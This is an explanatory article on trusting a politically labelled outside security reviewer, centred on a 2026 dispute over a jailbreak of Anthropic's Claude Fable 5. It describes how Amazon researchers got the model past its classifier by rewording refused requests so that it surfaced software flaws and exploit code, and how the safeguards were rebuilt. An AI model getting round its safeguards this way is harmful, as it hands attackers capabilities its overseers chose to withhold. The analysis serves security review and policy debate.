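# Can an AI lab's outside security review be trusted when the reviewer is linked to a political side?

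## Outside security reviews and the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In an outside security review, people who do not work for an AI model's developer assess the model, its safeguards or a reported flaw. The reviewers may be government testers, private security firms, academics or a single expert. Some start work before the model's release, while others start afterwards, when somebody claims to have found a weakness and the developer wants a second opinion. The commissioner of the review is whoever chooses the reviewer, sets the question and grants access, whether or not the reviewer is paid.

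The public can seldom check a security review's verdict, because the evidence often consists of attack methods that nobody wants to publish or comes from access that only the developer can give. People must therefore decide whether to trust the reviewer. One reason for distrust is a political association, meaning a link between the reviewer and a political side. The reviewer may have declared the link, it may be clear from donations or past office, others may infer it from the reviewer's allies, or opponents may simply assert it.

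In June 2026 a dispute of this kind arose over Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The company had asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, to assess a reported flaw in the model. The US government put export controls on the model because of the same flaw. According to *They screwed us*, an article on the American news site Axios, the Trump administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Much of what she claimed can be checked against later events, which is rare in such disputes.

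### What a review can cover

"Review" can refer to several different jobs. One is a capability test, which measures what a model can do for an attacker when no safeguards restrict it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has two practice "ranges" for this purpose. Kahn (2026) notes in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos, the model underlying Fable, was the first to complete both.

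A safeguard test examines the protections around a model. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past its safeguards. The most important safeguard here is the classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour; developers call a jailbreak universal when it unlocks a wide range of harmful ones. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

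In an appraisal of a reported flaw, the reviewer judges the significance of an attack that someone else has already carried out. Moussouris did this for Anthropic. An appraisal takes less labour than a test but more judgement, because the reviewer may have only a paper to work from. In her published posts, Moussouris describes reading the paper but does not describe a replication, in which a second party repeats the test to see whether it gives the same result.

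A reviewer's verdict usually mixes three kinds of claim: what somebody observed, how serious it is, and what should happen next. Another tester with access can confirm or refute the claim that a model produced a particular output in response to a given request. Judging how serious that output is also requires a baseline, since it matters much less if half a dozen public tools can produce it too. A recommendation requires all of this plus a view about who gains and who loses, including how many defenders a restriction hinders for each attacker it stops, how much caution is worthwhile, and how far to trust a government with the power to restrict. Security expertise helps with all three kinds of claim, but least with the recommendation. A reviewer can be right about the output and wrong about the policy, so it makes little sense to accept or reject a verdict as a whole.

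### From the release to the export controls

Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms long before the Fable dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the affair for Fortune from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, had accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of seeking regulation for its own advantage. In a later contract dispute, Anthropic wanted terms that kept its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the label in court.

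Relations improved in April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of companies so they could repair their own systems. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. It then added more companies, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off access when the government asked. They also relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

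On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon found that they could get Fable to reveal security flaws in code by rewording a request it had refused. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and was a launch partner in Glasswing.

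Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The two sides also disagree about the release. Axios reported that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. A source close to the company had earlier claimed only that Anthropic gave notice several times and nobody objected.

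The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. US export law treats giving a technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, so the rule covered even Anthropic's non-American staff. The company had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

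In a statement that night, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a small number of minor flaws, all already public, and said that other available models could find the same flaws without any bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials objected to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the weakness itself, and that there would have been no order if the company had paused access or moved to repair the weakness instead of dismissing it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

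Moussouris was talking to reporters by Saturday, June 13. She called the order "a misread of the research paper" in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the paper's contents. She then published her full appraisal, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on the website of her firm, Luta Security. She argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders, and that the government should lift the controls. Kahn discussed both this post and the "radical Democrat" remark on the afternoon of Monday, June 15, so both were circulating by then.

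Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. The rest of the sequence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

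### The reviewer and her interests

Moussouris founded and runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations receive and sort reports of flaws in their software, then repair the flaws. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, started Microsoft's first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) and designed the Pentagon's first. She also created the British government's first vulnerability disclosure programme and served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. These details come from the biographical notes under her own posts, though Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* describes her in similar terms.

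She also sits on the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she was publicly attacking a decision by a department she advises. Her seat is good evidence that her knowledge of export controls is relevant, but it is not evidence about her party or her independence from Anthropic.

The only direct statement about payment comes from Moussouris, who told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the verdict could still affect other financial, professional or personal stakes. Her firm sells help with vulnerability reports, and wide access to models that find flaws would presumably produce more reports to handle. Her later post advertises the firm as able to scale a client's vulnerability management "to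 meet the AI moment". The link is indirect, and few security consultants would have no business interest in the field, but readers should still know about it.

Her prior convictions seem to matter more. Moussouris served on the American technical delegation that spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. She writes on the Luta Security site that the controls its members added on "intrusion software" in 2013 were worded so broadly that they also covered routine defensive work. The delegation eventually won exemptions. She therefore came to Amazon's paper with a settled view that export controls on security tools tend to backfire. That is a possible source of point-of-view bias, a prior conviction that could sway a reviewer's judgement even though she gains nothing from the verdict. But the view also reflects her experience, and it is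 hard to separate the two. She had also signed an open letter to the Commerce Secretary opposing the controls, so she was publicly committed to a policy outcome while she was explaining the technical facts.

She disclosed all of this herself, or reporters got it from her directly. In the posts discussed here, neither she nor Anthropic says whether the company approached anyone else, what exactly it asked, or whether it had any say over what she published. Anthropic does not mention her in its June 12 statement or in its account of the redeployment.

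Axios, Fortune and Techdirt all printed a party label for her without citing a registration, donation, campaign post or statement of hers to support it. In the terms set out above, this is a political association that opponents assert.

### The label and its retellings

The remark comes late in the Axios article, in a background passage. Axios first quotes a White House official who said "our hands were tied", then writes that "the optics added fuel to the fire" after Anthropic's models went dark. According to Axios, Anthropic published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report, then enlisted an expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". She was celebrated by Chris Krebs, who led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him after the 2020 election for contradicting Trump's claims of fraud.

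Axios attaches no speaker to the two quoted words. They might be one official's phrase or a common view in the building.

Kahn gave the remark more weight. In his version, an unnamed source suggested that the decision to engage Moussouris might have inflamed tensions and triggered the export controls. He also quoted the label from that source, whereas Axios had used it in its own voice. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline*, an opinion piece on a technology-policy site, went furthest, claiming that the label was the reason for the shutdown and that White House officials had confirmed this on the record. But Axios named none of its officials, and none of those it quoted gave Moussouris's politics as a reason for the order. Techdirt did correct a smaller error in the Axios report, which said Trump "just fired" Krebs, by noting that the firing was in 2020.

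Part of this drift may have an innocent explanation. Techdirt quotes the Axios passage at length, but without the opening words about the models having gone dark. Either Techdirt cut them or Axios added them after publication. If Axios added them, the retellings look less careless, because the sentence about optics originally came right after an official's explanation of why the government had acted. In its follow-up, Axios wrote that the administration was now "casting" Moussouris as a radical Democrat, and that Anthropic had brought her in "during the spat". That makes the label sound more like a public line of attack than a private opinion, but Axios again names no speaker.

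The Axios text supports the claim that somebody in or near the administration held her supposed politics against Anthropic, and that this made a bad relationship worse after the order. It does not support the claim that the label caused the order.

Whether the label could still have contributed to the order depends partly on when she received the paper, and nobody has published that date. It must have been between June 9, when Fable came out, and June 13, when the Washington Examiner quoted her on the paper's contents in a story last updated at 7:30 p.m. Her own post says that Anthropic had "recently shared" the paper before it says that "nobody expected" the order, which hints that she had the paper before Friday evening. In Axios's account, the company enlisted her after the shutdown. If Axios is right, the label cannot have contributed to the order. If she had the paper earlier, the label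 could have contributed only if officials also knew of her role by Friday afternoon, and no account offers evidence that they did.

The order can be explained without reference to the reviewer. Amazon had called, the government had demanded action and found the response dismissive, and the security agencies were already uneasy about who had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, writing three days after Kahn, cover all of this and never mention her. It is quite possible that irritation over her made officials slower to lift the controls during the following two weeks, but the published accounts do not settle whether it did.

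### How her claims fared

Her claims about what Amazon observed have largely held up. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had worked with publicly documented flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and that the paper contained no new vulnerabilities in real code. Anthropic's June 12 description agrees with hers, but Anthropic had picked her, so it is hardly an independent check. At that point, Amazon would not confirm that it had done the testing.

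Moussouris's post described the model's final output as scripts that test whether a repair works. In its June 30 account, Anthropic conceded that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that such "proofs of concept" were the main worry. Both descriptions may well fit the same scripts, since a program that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw, and Moussouris had told the Examiner that the output could become proof-of-concept code after further steps. Still, her post gave readers only the defender's view of the output, while Amazon's side described how an attacker could use it. In mid-June she believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so there was apparently no other outside reviewer to describe the attacker's view.

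Her strongest statement about the technique's seriousness was that it "is not a guardrail bypass". She told Wong that it was "the model working as intended". This fits poorly with her remark to the Examiner on June 13 that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails", and it goes further than what Anthropic itself eventually said.

On June 30 Anthropic called Amazon's technique a minor bypass. It said it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still far from anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and said it made the margin much larger for Fable than in any earlier launch. By its account, Amazon's technique got into the margin but not past it.

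Anthropic supports the low rating by comparing Fable with other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws Fable had identified. It also reports trying eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce the exploit. If these results are right, they support Moussouris's central judgement on severity, that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not already get.

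The comparison is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own product, in a dispute that threatened its business, and because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were easy to find. An administration official had told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. To address that concern, a tester would check whether the reworded request gets Fable to find a flaw in real software that Mythos can find but the other models cannot. Anthropic reports no such test in these posts.

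Anthropic also reports support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. The company writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair report of their view, it is striking, because the same department had found the old safeguards inadequate on June 12. But whatever CAISI's standing as an evaluator, this account of its view comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards it praises. The reported view is also about the safeguards in general, so it does not show that CAISI shared Moussouris's view of this particular technique.

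Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed scale. After Fable's return Anthropic published a draft of one, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, Amazon among them. The draft rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), the letters standing for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores go into the rating:

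- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a security flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been rated severe, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

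If we take Anthropic's comparison at face value, Amazon's finding would seem to score zero for capability gain under the draft, and so be rated CJS-0. That roughly matches Moussouris's verdict. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the scale after the dispute and put first the test it had been arguing from since June 12.

The draft allows raters to raise a jailbreak's level above its calculated score for several reasons, including that it exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Moussouris offered the impossibility of a repair as a reason for calm, but under the draft it would be a reason for more concern, at least where the capability is dangerous.

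She wanted the government to lift the controls, and it did on June 30, but only after Anthropic had altered the model's behaviour, which she had argued against. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. The administration has not conceded in any of these accounts that the order was a mistake. Lifting the controls is therefore poor evidence that she was right about the policy, and the original order was also poor evidence that she was wrong about the flaw.

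### Did the new classifier fix the behaviour?

Her claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was a prediction that could be tested within three weeks. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, it says, the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. By that account, her prediction, taken literally, was wrong.

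In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had warned such repairs would only slow defenders, and "that is exactly what happened". She cites Anthropic's admission that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which she describes as the daily work of defence.

Anthropic has acknowledged that false alarms rose but has not said by how much. An early user wrote in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that the guardrails at launch already "essentially prevent" any use of Fable for cybersecurity. If so, defenders had little security work left to lose on Fable, and the additional false alarms mainly affect ordinary programmers whose requests happen to look suspicious.

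What happens to a blocked request also bears on the word "meaningfully". Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. For flaws like those in Amazon's report, the repair seems to add very little security, because an attacker gets the answer from a different model. This supports Moussouris, but it also reduces the harm she complains of, because a defender gets the answer from Opus 4.8 too. The switch makes a real difference only on harder problems, where Fable is better than Opus, and those are the problems on which a jailbreak would be dangerous. She cannot easily argue both that other models do just as well and that sending defenders to one of them leaves them badly exposed, unless she means different tasks in each case.

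The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants of it. A classifier could block that technique but miss the same request in different words, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged.

On June 13, Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that there was no way to stop the technique "without making the models less effective" at finding bugs and producing tests for repairs. That claim has proved more accurate than the blunter sentence she published afterwards. Anthropic admits there is a trade-off, though strictly speaking the classifier leaves the model's abilities unchanged and restricts who can use them and for what. Anthropic has not released the figures needed to judge how large the drawback is and whether the extra safety is worth it. Those figures are the rate of false alarms on ordinary coding before and after the change,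 and the share of reworded attacks that still get through.

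## The view that a reviewer's politics is a reason for doubt

The officials who spoke to reporters in June 2026 gave Katie Moussouris a political label but no argument for why it mattered. The nearest thing to a reason in the Axios article that reported the label is a complaint from a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between the two sides. The source was describing how the company talks to the White House and did not address whether a Democrat can judge a software flaw fairly. Any case for the administration's view must therefore come mostly from professional standards and from theory about biased advice.

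There are two arguments for doubting a reviewer because of her politics. The bias argument is that her politics may sway her verdict. If she wants one side to win, she may judge a flaw to be small when a neutral expert would judge it to be large. The acceptance argument is that even a fair verdict achieves little if the people who must act on it distrust the reviewer. Proof that she judged well would answer the bias argument but not the acceptance argument, because officials could still reject a sound verdict.

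### Political conviction in the rules for auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and writes the standards that government auditors follow, known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), covers performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. It does not bind a private expert whom a company asks for an opinion, but it is a useful reference because GAO has to keep the trust of both political parties.

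GAO's *Independence* section lists seven threats to an auditor's independence. Along with financial interest, close relationships and outside pressure, it includes a "bias threat", the danger that "political, ideological, social, or other convictions" will lead an auditor to a position that is not objective. So the idea behind the administration's complaint has a basis in auditing standards.

GAO's examples of a bias threat lend less support to the administration's case, because they all require a connection to the work, and party affiliation alone is not among them. One example is an auditor whose preconceptions about a programme's objectives are strong enough to affect objectivity. Another is an auditor whose objectivity could be affected by political convictions that come from membership of, employment in or loyalty to a group, policy or level of government.

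Auditors must then judge how serious the threat is, both alone and combined with any others. GAO's test is whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably think the auditor independent. This hypothetical person has relevant skills and weighs all the facts, including any safeguards. If the test is met, the threat is acceptable. Otherwise the auditors need safeguards, such as having another organisation repeat part of the work or an uninvolved auditor review it. Under GAO's standards, auditors should turn down or stop a job if no safeguard makes the threat acceptable, with narrow exceptions.

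GAO applies the test to two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind, means that neither the commissioner nor other loyalties sway the reviewer's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed third party would have no good reason to think they did. The administration's opinion of Moussouris cannot settle the question of appearance, since the administration was a party to the quarrel. Nor can the opinion of a newspaper reader who knows only the political label, since GAO's test requires the third party to be informed.

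GAO lets its staff hold private political beliefs but polices conduct and loyalties that bear on a particular job. According to GAO (2024), its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, acknowledged that "we all have personal political beliefs" but called "remaining and appearing nonpartisan" vital to the agency's reputation. She also discussed social media and which election activities staff may join. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* adds that analysts and auditors attest to their independence every two weeks.

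### How advisory bodies handle strong views

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine, have separate rules for financial interests and opinions. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars people from a committee if its work could directly and predictably affect their financial interests. The only exception is when the Academies can find no one else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict.

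Under their policy, the Academies exclude people for financial conflicts of interest, but not for strong opinions if they remain open to changing them. This applies even to people with "strongly held views or biases" and to people close to a group that has taken a strong position, though the Academies may then need to appoint others with contrasting views for balance.

Members must also disclose their public statements from the past five years on issues central to the committee's work, and recent positions in organisations that have taken a public stand on those issues. A catch-all clause requires them to disclose anything else they know of that could significantly affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity. Under these rules, Moussouris would have had to disclose her record on export controls and her signature on the open letter against the order, both of which she made public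 herself. The policy does not mention party membership, but the catch-all clause might well cover it once a White House has made it an issue.

The policy is written for committees, whose members can balance one another. Moussouris is the only outside reviewer of the Amazon paper whom Anthropic is known to have enlisted, and a single reviewer can't provide that balance.

The US *Federal Advisory Committee Act* similarly says that a law creating an advisory committee must require its membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The law must also protect the committee's advice from improper influence by whoever appoints the members. Guidance from the General Services Administration, which oversees the system, requires agencies to write a plan for achieving balance on committees they set up at their own discretion (GSA 2011). But as the National Academies have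 pointed out, the Act applies these rules to executive-branch committees only "to the extent they are applicable", and does not say what that extent is.

It is also unclear whose views need balancing. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, found that officials apply a double standard when they read the Act, judging members appointed as experts by their professional competence and members appointed to represent a group by their political interests. Anthropic enlisted Moussouris as an expert, so under that practice officials would have considered her expertise and ignored her party. The administration treated her as a representative when it gave her a party label.

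That practice may be too generous to experts, who have politics too. But the opposite course can weaken a panel. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* warns that pressure to rid panels of bias sometimes leads organisers to pick people for "mere neutrality", or to accept less qualified people for the sake of balance, including ideological balance. This would be a particular problem for an AI developer, because specialists who can judge an attack on a frontier model are presumably scarce. Good rules don't guarantee good panels either. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer watchdog, examined how the Academies chose their committees and reported serious breaches of both the conflict rule and the balance rule.

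### How much a leaning should lower confidence

The standards treat a reviewer's convictions as a threat but give no guidance on how much a reader should discount a verdict because of them. The simple arithmetic below uses invented rates, but the pattern it produces helps a reader decide.

Suppose a reader thinks a reported flaw is as likely to be minor as serious, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A neutral reviewer says "minor" in 90% of cases where a flaw is minor and in 20% of cases where it is serious. If she says "minor" about this flaw, the reader multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those rates, 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The odds that the flaw is minor become 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%.

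A reviewer who leans towards "minor" might say "minor" half the time regardless of the evidence and otherwise judge exactly as the neutral reviewer does. She would then say "minor" in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of minor cases and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of serious ones. The ratio falls to about 1.58, and a "minor" verdict from her raises the probability only to 61%.

If she instead says "serious", against her leaning, her verdict is as strong as the neutral reviewer's. The neutral reviewer says "serious" in 10% of minor cases and 80% of serious ones, a ratio of 1 to 8, which lowers the probability that the flaw is minor to 11%. The leaning reviewer says it only when she has weighed the evidence, which halves both rates, to 5% and 40%, and leaves the ratio and the result the same.

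| Reviewer | Chance the flaw is minor if she says "minor" | Chance the flaw is minor if she says "serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 11% |
| Says "minor" regardless half the time | 61% | 11% |
| Says "serious" regardless half the time | 82% | 38% |
| One chance in five that she leans towards "minor", otherwise neutral | 76% | 11% |

The last row comes closest to describing someone who has read an unsupported label in the press. That reader knows only that somebody hostile says the reviewer leans to one side. If there is a one in five chance that the reviewer does, the verdict loses about six points, compared with 21 for a known leaning of the same strength. The size of the discount therefore depends on how likely the label is to be true, and on how likely such a leaning is to push the reviewer towards this particular verdict.

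A second reviewer with the opposite leaning can restore much of the lost information. Suppose he says "serious" half the time regardless of what he finds, but this time he agrees that the case is "minor". He says "minor" in 45% of minor cases and 10% of serious ones, a ratio of 4.5. Multiplying the two reviewers' ratios gives odds of about 7.1 to 1, or an 88% probability that the case is minor. If two neutral reviewers agreed, the probability would be 95%. If each partisan gives the verdict that suits his or her side, it is 49%, and the reader has learned almost nothing.

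Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reviewers err independently, meaning that once the flaw's true severity is known, one reviewer's verdict does not help predict the other's. Independence would be doubtful if both reviewers worked from the same paper. In the extreme case, where their honest readings always coincide, the pair gives 82%, the same as the second reviewer alone, instead of 88%. Opposite politics does not make two people's technical mistakes independent, and separate tests of the model would do more to achieve that.

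### When biased advice is worth having

By this arithmetic, a verdict against the reviewer's leaning is worth as much as a neutral one, but never more. The political scientist Randall Calvert went further in *The value of biased information* (1985), arguing that a rational decision maker may, in some reasonable circumstances, do best to consult advisers who share their own leaning. He assumes only that people maximise utility and that their knowledge and advice are imperfect, and the result does not depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant to hear. Myers applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998). She argued that when a biased adviser unexpectedly recommends against a plan, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

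That could be true if the reviewer had a different kind of leaning. Suppose she always weighs the evidence but says "serious" only when it is overwhelming, which happens with 30% of serious flaws and 1% of minor ones. When she says it, the chance that the flaw is minor is 3%, compared with 11% when a neutral reviewer says it.

Suppose an executive wants to keep a model on sale and will withdraw it only if the chance that the flaw is minor falls below 5%. Asking the neutral reviewer is pointless, because neither of her answers would change the decision. The biased reviewer would change it if she called the flaw serious. If she called it minor, the probability that it is minor would rise only to 59%, so her answer would be of little use to anyone who did not already agree.

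This theory suggests that if Moussouris did lean towards Anthropic, she was a good person for the company to consult in private. Its executives would have had good reason to believe her if she had told them the flaw was serious. By the same reasoning, her actual verdict was weak evidence for outsiders, especially for an administration that already thought the flaw serious. Officials would have given more weight to the same verdict from a reviewer they considered hostile to Anthropic.

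These calculations all assume that a reviewer's habits are fixed, but real advisers may change what they say depending on who else is advising. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. In some cases the leader does best to exclude the ally, because the informed adviser is then more truthful. The leader drops the informed adviser only when that adviser's bias is larger still. So adding a reviewer from the other side does not always help, and a reviewer's knowledge can justify accepting some bias. However, the model covers private advice to a leader, whereas a published review also has to persuade the public.

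### When the verdict has to persuade officials

The acceptance argument does not depend on what the reviewer was thinking. GAO has said that, to be effective, advisory committees must be balanced "and be perceived as being" balanced. Anthropic had a similar practical problem in June 2026 because, whatever the merits of the appraisal, the people who could lift the export controls worked for the administration.

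The earlier figures show how much less a distrusted reviewer's finding persuades officials, even entirely rational ones. If an official thinks there is only a 20% chance that the flaw is minor, a neutral reviewer's finding of "minor" would raise that to 53%. The same finding raises it to just 28% if he believes it comes from the reviewer who leans half the time. Even if he is wrong about her, the company loses most of the value of a sound appraisal.

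A suspicious listener may even shift toward the opposite of what a speaker claims. Some studies have found that negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' support for that candidate, and *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that this can happen in a model of rational choice. Something similar could happen with a security flaw. If an official believes that a company calls in a friendly expert mainly when it has something serious to hide, hearing the expert call the flaw "minor" gives the official reason for more alarm.

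The acceptance argument seems right as advice to a company choosing a reviewer, but it is a much weaker reason for anyone else to doubt the verdict. A reader who has no view of Moussouris learns nothing about the flaw from officials' dislike of her. The argument also gives each side an easy veto, since a party that expects an unwelcome verdict only has to label the reviewer partisan and then cite its own distrust. GAO's test guards against this because it relies on what a reasonable and informed person would think, and an angry official may not meet that standard.

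Different audiences also want different reviewers. Axios reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter against the order, which suggests that much of Moussouris's profession would have welcomed her position. A reviewer chosen to please the White House might not have persuaded those readers, so a company that wants to persuade both groups may need more than one reviewer.

### What a party label could predict in this dispute

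The bias argument works against Moussouris only if her supposed party affiliation would make her prefer a particular verdict here. That link would be obvious in a dispute over abortion or taxes, but it is less clear why Democrats as such would want a jailbreak in a commercial AI model to be minor.

A reviewer's politics would most plausibly bias the review through hostility to the administration. The government had acted against a company because of the flaw, so it would look foolish if the flaw was minor. A strong partisan on the other side might enjoy that result and stop looking for evidence against it. This would be a bias threat in GAO's sense, because the loyalty would bear directly on the question under review. The threat would exist whatever the reviewer thought of Anthropic.

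The link between a reviewer's politics and fondness for Anthropic is weaker. Some in the administration saw the company as an opponent, but it has ties to both parties. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, said the company had hired Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. That is the chief executive's own account, written to answer critics. But The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reports that Anthropic confirmed working with Harrison Fields, a former deputy press secretary in Trump's White House, and that its employee-funded political committee backs candidates from both parties. The same article describes the company's two lawsuits against the administration. A Democrat might cheer those lawsuits, but mostly out of hostility to the administration.

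Opinions about the danger of AI do not divide neatly by party either. Thubron, in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*, reports an unconfirmed claim by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, that the head of the National Security Agency told him Mythos 5 had broken into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. Warner's account helped the case for restriction. One senator proves little, and what Mythos can do without Fable's safeguards is a separate question from how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. Still, his example is a reason not to assume that all Democrats would lean the same way.

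Moussouris's professional convictions predict her verdict far better than her politics do. Once Fable was back, she wrote that the industry should push for "broad defender access as fast as we can". She wrote this after her verdict, so the dispute may have hardened her view, but she has objected to export controls on security tools for years. Many of her colleagues wanted the same outcome, and CyberScoop reported that other security and AI experts also sharply disagreed with the White House. Knowing a reviewer's party would improve the prediction only if security specialists with similar experience but different politics reached different verdicts on the Amazon paper, and nobody has published such a comparison.

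A reader who already discounts the reviewer's verdict for her professional convictions risks counting the same thing twice by discounting it further for her supposed party. A further discount is justified only if party loyalty would influence her judgment in some additional way. Hostility to the administration could do so, but the evidence for it should be something she has said or done about the administration. The published accounts contain only the political label, and her criticism of the order is poor evidence of partisanship because so many others in her field made it too.

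The discount should also vary with the kind of claim. Amazon, Anthropic and apparently the government all had the findings, so if Moussouris had misdescribed what the model produced, one of them might have contradicted her. A reviewer in that position is unlikely to ignore the evidence half the time. She had more freedom in her broader conclusion. Kahn reports her view that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using the technique. That kind of conclusion depends partly on trust in the government, so a reviewer's politics, if known, would be most relevant here.

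## The view that findings should be judged apart from the reviewer

Security specialists' standard answer to questions about a reviewer's politics is to test the flaw instead. A good report of a software flaw includes the steps that produce it. Anyone with the same software can follow those steps, and if the flaw appears, it is real no matter who found it or why. On this view, nobody learns anything about Fable 5 from the fact that officials called Katie Moussouris a "radical Democrat" or that Anthropic picked her.

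Judging findings apart from the reviewer has worked well in ordinary software security. It was much harder to do in June 2026, when the evidence was private and Anthropic had switched the model off.

### How companies handle reports from people they distrust

Many software companies handle reports of security flaws through a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately sends the company instructions for reproducing the flaw. If the company's engineers can reproduce it, they rate how serious it is, write a fix and agree a publication date with the finder. Once the details are public, other people can check both the flaw and the fix. Finders often set a deadline so that a company can't bury a report. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Apple and Microsoft compete with Google, but they fix the flaws Project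 Zero finds because their own engineers can reproduce them.

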